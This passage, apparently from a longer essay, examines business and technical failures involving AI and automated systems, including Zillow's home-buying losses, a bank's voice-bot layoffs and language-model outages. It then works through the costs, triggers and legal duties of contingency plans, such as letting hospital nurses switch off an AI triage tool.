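
Part of this was forecasting error. Chief executive Rich Barton said home prices were far less predictable than the company had expected. On the earnings call, Zillow Group (2021) said its forecasts had missed in both directions, and its return on a home had swung from a gain of about 5.8% to a loss of 5% to 7%. A company can correct a model that is always 3% too high by subtracting 3%, but no fixed adjustment will correct a model that is too low in one quarter and too high in the next.

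Zillow's public price estimate, the Zestimate, looked accurate all the while. Zillow Group's *Form 10-K* for 2021 gives a median error of 2.65% for homes on the market and 7.26% for others. But the Zestimate values a home today, which is an easier task than forecasting its price after a renovation. A median also hides what happens when sellers choose. Suppose that half of a company's offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low, and that 60% of owners accept the high ones and 20% the low ones. Three quarters of its purchases are then overpriced, and it overpays by 2.5% on average with a model that is right on average. (These numbers are invented, and it is hard to say from outside how much of Zillow's loss came from this.)

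Errors on single houses also matter much less than an error about the whole market. With 7,000 homes at $400,000 and an independent error of 5% on each, the total would typically be off by about

$$0.05\times 400{,}000\times\sqrt{7{,}000}\approx \$1.7\text{ million}.$$

If the same 5% error affects every house, the total is off by $140 million. This is a common-cause failure, as when the San Francisco blackout affected many cars at once.

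The rest came from business decisions. Zillow chose to buy three homes for every one it sold, and it lacked the capacity to renovate them. In October it stopped signing new purchase contracts for the rest of the year and blamed a renovation backlog, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). The backlog also made forecasting harder, because Zillow had to predict prices further ahead for houses awaiting renovation. Barton added that the business would need too much capital at the scale where it could make steady profits (Fortune, 2021). If Zillow had used the same model but bought a tenth as many houses, it would have had a bad quarter but still had other options.

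Stopping also took time. Two weeks after the October pause, the company expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy. The decision to stop came too late to avoid this loss because the company had to honour its existing contracts.

The November forecast also turned out to be wrong. In February 2022 Barton told investors that the homes were selling faster and at better prices than projected, RISMedia reported, and Zillow Group's fourth-quarter losses on houses were smaller than it had expected. The Homes division still lost $650 million over the year, before interest, tax and some other costs. I don't think the better sales prove that closing was a mistake, because the market could just as easily have moved the other way.

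### The Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot to answer telephone calls. *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts* (Campbell, 2025) puts the total at 90 jobs, including these 45 in direct banking. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*.

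Staff gave a different account. The Finance Sector Union's *WIN* reports that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and the bank withdrew the cuts in August.

The union called the bank's claim an outright lie, but both accounts could be true. If weekly calls rose from 50,000 before the bot arrived to 55,000 afterwards, and the bot took 2,000 of them, staff would still have 3,000 more calls to answer than before, but a manager who looked only at the bot's results would see a success.

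Even if the figure is accurate, 2,000 fewer calls a week is a weak reason to cut 45 jobs. If each of the 45 people spent 30 hours a week on the phone, the missing calls would have to average about 40 minutes to account for their work. At six minutes a call, 2,000 calls would occupy about seven people. This is only a rough check, because the jobs may have included other duties, but someone could have done it in a few minutes in July.

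HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* reports the bank's statement that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were therefore not redundant. The bank apologised to the staff. According to the union, managers admitted that they had not properly considered that the rise in calls would last for months. Outsiders can't check either account without the total number of calls. There is no sign that the bot malfunctioned.

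The bank could reverse its decision mainly because the dispute came early. It could still offer the 45 people their own jobs, a move to another role or a payment to leave. Half a year later, it would have had to recruit and train replacements while customers kept calling. Keeping the staff through one busy season before deciding would have cost a known sum in wages.

### When the supplier's model disappears

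Zillow and the bank controlled their own systems, but many organisations now rent a language model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic and can lose access to it through no decision of their own.

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages on the morning of 3 September 2026. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the companies' explanations. OpenAI reported a routing error starting at about 7:43 am Pacific Time, which it fixed about half an hour later, and then a second period of errors. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem, which ended by 9:16 am. A failure at SpaceXAI's computing centre in Memphis took down some Grok services for about three and a half hours. According to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*, users sent the tracking site Downdetector more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT, though one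 person can send several reports and most people send none.

Nobody has confirmed a common cause. PC-Tablet's *OpenAI Reports ChatGPT Outage as Users Face High Latency and Errors* puts ChatGPT's availability from June to August at 99.67%, which means about seven hours of downtime in three months. If three services were each down 0.33% of the time, independently of one another, all three would be down together for

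$$0.0033^3\times 8{,}760\text{ hours}\approx 1\text{ second}$$

a year. That makes pure coincidence look doubtful, but the calculation is crude. Outages probably cluster in working hours, when engineers change things and traffic is heavy, and users who leave one failing service may overload another. SpaceXAI also apologised to its "impacted compute partners", so at least some other companies depended on the Memphis centre.

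A second supplier might not have helped a customer that morning. Cursor, whose programming tool uses models from several companies, still had trouble, which it attributed to the problems at Grok and Claude. An outage can also start with one of the AI company's own suppliers. OpenAI (2026) traced an outage on 23 July to failed network maintenance at one of its infrastructure providers. After the first recovery, the provider's automatic protection against attack traffic caused a second wave of disruption.

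Withdrawals last longer than outages. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order that barred foreign nationals from using its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. General access to Fable 5 returned 19 days later, on 1 July. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few customers are likely to have built much on it. The law firm Steptoe concluded that nothing critical should depend on a single model.

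It is not clear how much users suffer from such a loss. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten heavy users in South Korea to work without language models for four days and keep a diary. They put tasks off, accepted poorer writing and often underestimated how long the work would take. One described himself as a developer who couldn't even catch a bug. But they also said they understood their own work better, and some found asking colleagues more useful than asking the model. With only ten volunteers, at least half of them students, the study is weak evidence for any general claim.

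Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 was a larger test. *Beyond Code* (2025) cites an earlier study of Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, which found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of their work. Less experienced programmers seemed to do better. The study covered a short period and the tools of 2023, when people used language models for far less of their work, so it would be rash to expect the same result now.

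### The parts of a plan

A hypothetical hospital emergency department sees 240 patients a day, and an AI tool sorts them on arrival into five levels of urgency. The numbers in this example are invented, and a working plan would need real ones in their place.

| Part | What the hospital decides in advance |
|---|---|
| Trigger | No answer from the tool for five minutes, or five underrated patients in a daily sample of 20 |
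| Authority | The senior nurse on shift can switch the tool off without asking anyone |
| Substitute | Nurses sort patients with a five-level scale on paper |
| Capacity | Two nurses ready to sort patients on busy shifts, and a third on call |
| Rollback | The tool's previous version stays installed, with its settings |
| Communication | Named people tell the doctors, the ambulance service and the supplier |
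| Rehearsal | One unannounced shift without the tool every three months |
| Restart | 300 patients in a row without a dangerous error, while nurses still decide |

The trigger has two parts because a tool can stop giving ratings or give wrong ones. Staff can easily notice when the ratings stop. To catch wrong ratings, a nurse rates 20 randomly chosen patients a day without seeing the tool's rating. Suppose that on ordinary days the nurse rates 5% of patients as more urgent than the tool's rating indicates. If five or more such cases in a day's sample set off an alarm, chance alone will set it off on about one ordinary day in 390. If conditions change and the share rises to 25%, the alarm has a 59% probability of going off on the first day and an 83% probability of going off within two days. A hospital that finds two days too long can use a larger sample, but this takes more nursing time.

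A trigger is of little use if the person who sees it has to persuade someone else before acting. Managers who have staked money or reputation on a system have reasons to wait for more evidence, and at Zillow a few weeks of waiting meant buying thousands of houses. The nurse should be free to stop the tool without approval, even though some of those stops will be mistakes.

The paper scale doesn't depend on the network. An electronic form on the same network would fail along with the tool, as would a second AI tool in the same data centre. The substitute only needs to be good enough, but it should share as little as possible with what it replaces.

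Plans based on average demand can leave too little capacity for peaks. A nurse who needs five minutes per patient can sort twelve an hour, which is enough for an average of ten arrivals an hour. If arrivals rise to 20 an hour, the queue grows by eight an hour. After three hours, 24 people are waiting, and the last of them will wait two hours. Two nurses can keep up. An epidemic can fill the waiting room and also bring patients unlike those in the tool's training data, so the hospital should plan for losing the tool when demand is highest.

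Returning to an earlier software version (rollback) helps when a new version caused the problem, as Waymo's August 2025 release did around school buses. It doesn't help when a hospital's software performs worse because its patients have changed. Rollback can also fail. In an outage OpenAI describes, engineers restored service by undoing a faulty configuration change, but an undetected bug in the deployment system then contributed to a second round of failures. A hospital should test its rollback procedure before it needs it.

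Besides telling people that the tool is off, someone must review the records of patients it rated after it probably went wrong, because some of them may still be in the waiting room with the wrong label. If detecting the fault takes two days, that could mean 480 records. The supplier also needs a telephone number that somebody answers, which California now requires of robotaxi companies.

Rehearsals keep the nurses in practice and test the assumption that each patient takes five minutes. If the real figure is eight, two nurses can sort only 15 patients an hour and the plan fails at the peak. The diary study suggests that people who are used to an AI model underestimate such times.

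Before the restart, the tool runs in the background while the nurses make the decisions. By the rule given earlier for rare errors, if it handles 300 patients without a dangerous error, the hospital can be 95% confident that the rate of such errors is below about 1%. Even a tool that works well, making one such error in 500 patients, would fail this test about 45% of the time, and the hospital would have to investigate the error and start counting again. A tool that still underrated one patient in 40 would almost never pass. The 300 patients should include the kind that led to the original problem, because results from a quiet weekend after the epidemic would reveal little about how the tool handles them.

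### What a backup is worth

Let $p$ be the chance of a serious failure in a year, $L_0$ the loss without a backup and $L_1$ the loss with one. On average, the backup saves

$$p\,(L_0-L_1)$$

a year. With a 10% chance of failure, a loss of $5 million without a backup and $1 million with one, this comes to $0.10\times 4=0.4$ million, so the backup is worth up to $400,000 a year.

An accountant can estimate the losses fairly easily by working out what a week without the system would cost. The probability of a failure is harder to estimate. IBTimes Australia's *Is ChatGPT Down?* cites a monitoring service that counted 45 incidents at OpenAI in the 90 days to late October 2026, with a median length of just under two hours. Those were ordinary outages, and there are almost no such records for failures in unfamiliar conditions. By the calculation used earlier for the 13 airspeed failures, an organisation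 that has used a system for ten years without a serious failure can rule out only a yearly chance above about 26%. After three years the limit is 63%. Few AI systems have been in use unchanged for even that long, and a clean record covers only past conditions, while the backup is meant for different ones. If the true chance could be anything from 1% to 26%, the backup in the example is worth anything from $40,000 to about $1 million a year.

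It is often easier to turn the question round. A backup that costs $B$ a year pays for itself if

$$p>\frac{B}{L_0-L_1}.$$

At $200,000 a year, the threshold is a 5% annual chance of a serious failure, or about one every 20 years. Managers who can't say whether the chance is 8% or 15% may still agree that it is above 5%, in which case they don't need an exact figure.

The formula also gives the value of rehearsing a backup. Suppose an untested backup works half the time, a rehearsed one works nine times in ten, and a backup that doesn't work saves nothing. Rehearsal then adds $0.10\times 0.4\times 4=0.16$ million, or $160,000 a year, which would pay for many practice days.

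Average losses can understate how much an organisation should spend on a backup. A company that would go bankrupt after losing $5 million should pay more than $400,000 to avoid it, for the same reason that people insure their houses. The $5 million also usually includes only the organisation's own losses. When Waymo's cars blocked an ambulance, the patient suffered a delay that would not appear in the company's calculation. Such harm to outsiders is the best argument for making some backups compulsory.

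### Legal duties and voluntary advice

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for *high-risk* systems, which include tools for triaging emergency patients. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them safely with a stop button or something similar. Article 15 requires the systems to be accurate and resilient to errors and faults. It mentions "backup or fail-safe plans" as one possible way to achieve this but does not require them. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the training and authority for it, and to suspend a system that they have reason to think is dangerous.

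None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. Even then, the hospital in the example could comply with Articles 14 and 15 and still have too few nurses to take over.

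Financial firms in the EU have faced stricter rules since January 2025 under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers AI as part of information technology in general. Firms must have continuity and recovery plans, and all but the smallest must test them at least once a year and after major changes to critical systems. Firms also need an exit plan, with alternatives identified in advance, for outside services that support critical functions. A European bank that ran a critical service on one rented language model would have to show how it could manage without that model. DORA does not apply to the Commonwealth Bank's Australian call centre, and it does not set staffing levels in any case.

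The American *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023, is voluntary but addresses the subject more directly than either law. It recommends contingency processes for failures in high-risk AI from outside suppliers, clear responsibility for switching off a system that misbehaves, and evidence that a system can fail safely when it operates beyond its knowledge limits. It gives no numbers for any of these, so an organisation can claim to follow it with a minimal plan. Rules for particular machines, such as the vehicle regulations on stopping safely, are more exact because the regulators know what the machine does.

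There seems to be no reliable public count of how many organisations have tested a plan for losing an AI system, and DORA doesn't oblige firms to publish their test results. A survey that asked only whether a company had a plan would probably overstate how prepared it was. Air France had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, but the crew of Flight 447 didn't follow it. It would be more useful to ask when staff last worked a full shift without the system and how much they got done.

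### Whether a worse backup is worth having

Some managers object that a backup costs too much and does the job worse than the AI, and they are sometimes right about the cost. A marketing team that loses its language model for two hours can wait, and avoiding the delay isn't worth paying a second supplier. Waiting is a good plan when the outage is short and the delay harms nobody, but the team should still decide what it would do if the model were withdrawn for three weeks.

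The nurses' paper scale matters only when the tool is missing or wrong, so the complaint about quality is mistaken in comparing it with the tool on an ordinary day. Suppose that 24 of the 240 daily patients are urgent. The tool misses 2% of them when it works normally and 25% in unfamiliar conditions, while nurses with the paper scale miss 4%. Switching to paper during a failure would prevent about five wrong ratings of urgent patients a day, even though the nurses miss twice as many as the tool does at its best.

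False alarms are the better part of the objection, because each one replaces a good tool with a weaker substitute. In this example, a needless day on paper costs about half a missed patient. The hospital should therefore switch whenever the chance $p$ that the tool has really failed satisfies

$$5.04\,p>0.48\,(1-p),$$

which means whenever $p$ is above about 9%. If failures begin on one day in 1,000, the daily sample of 20 gives an alarm that is right about 19% of the time. Four alarms out of five would be false, and the nurse should still obey them.

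If nurses who were out of practice missed 15% of urgent patients, the threshold would rise to about 57%, and the same alarm would no longer justify the switch. The hospital would then have to improve either the alarm or the nurses' performance.
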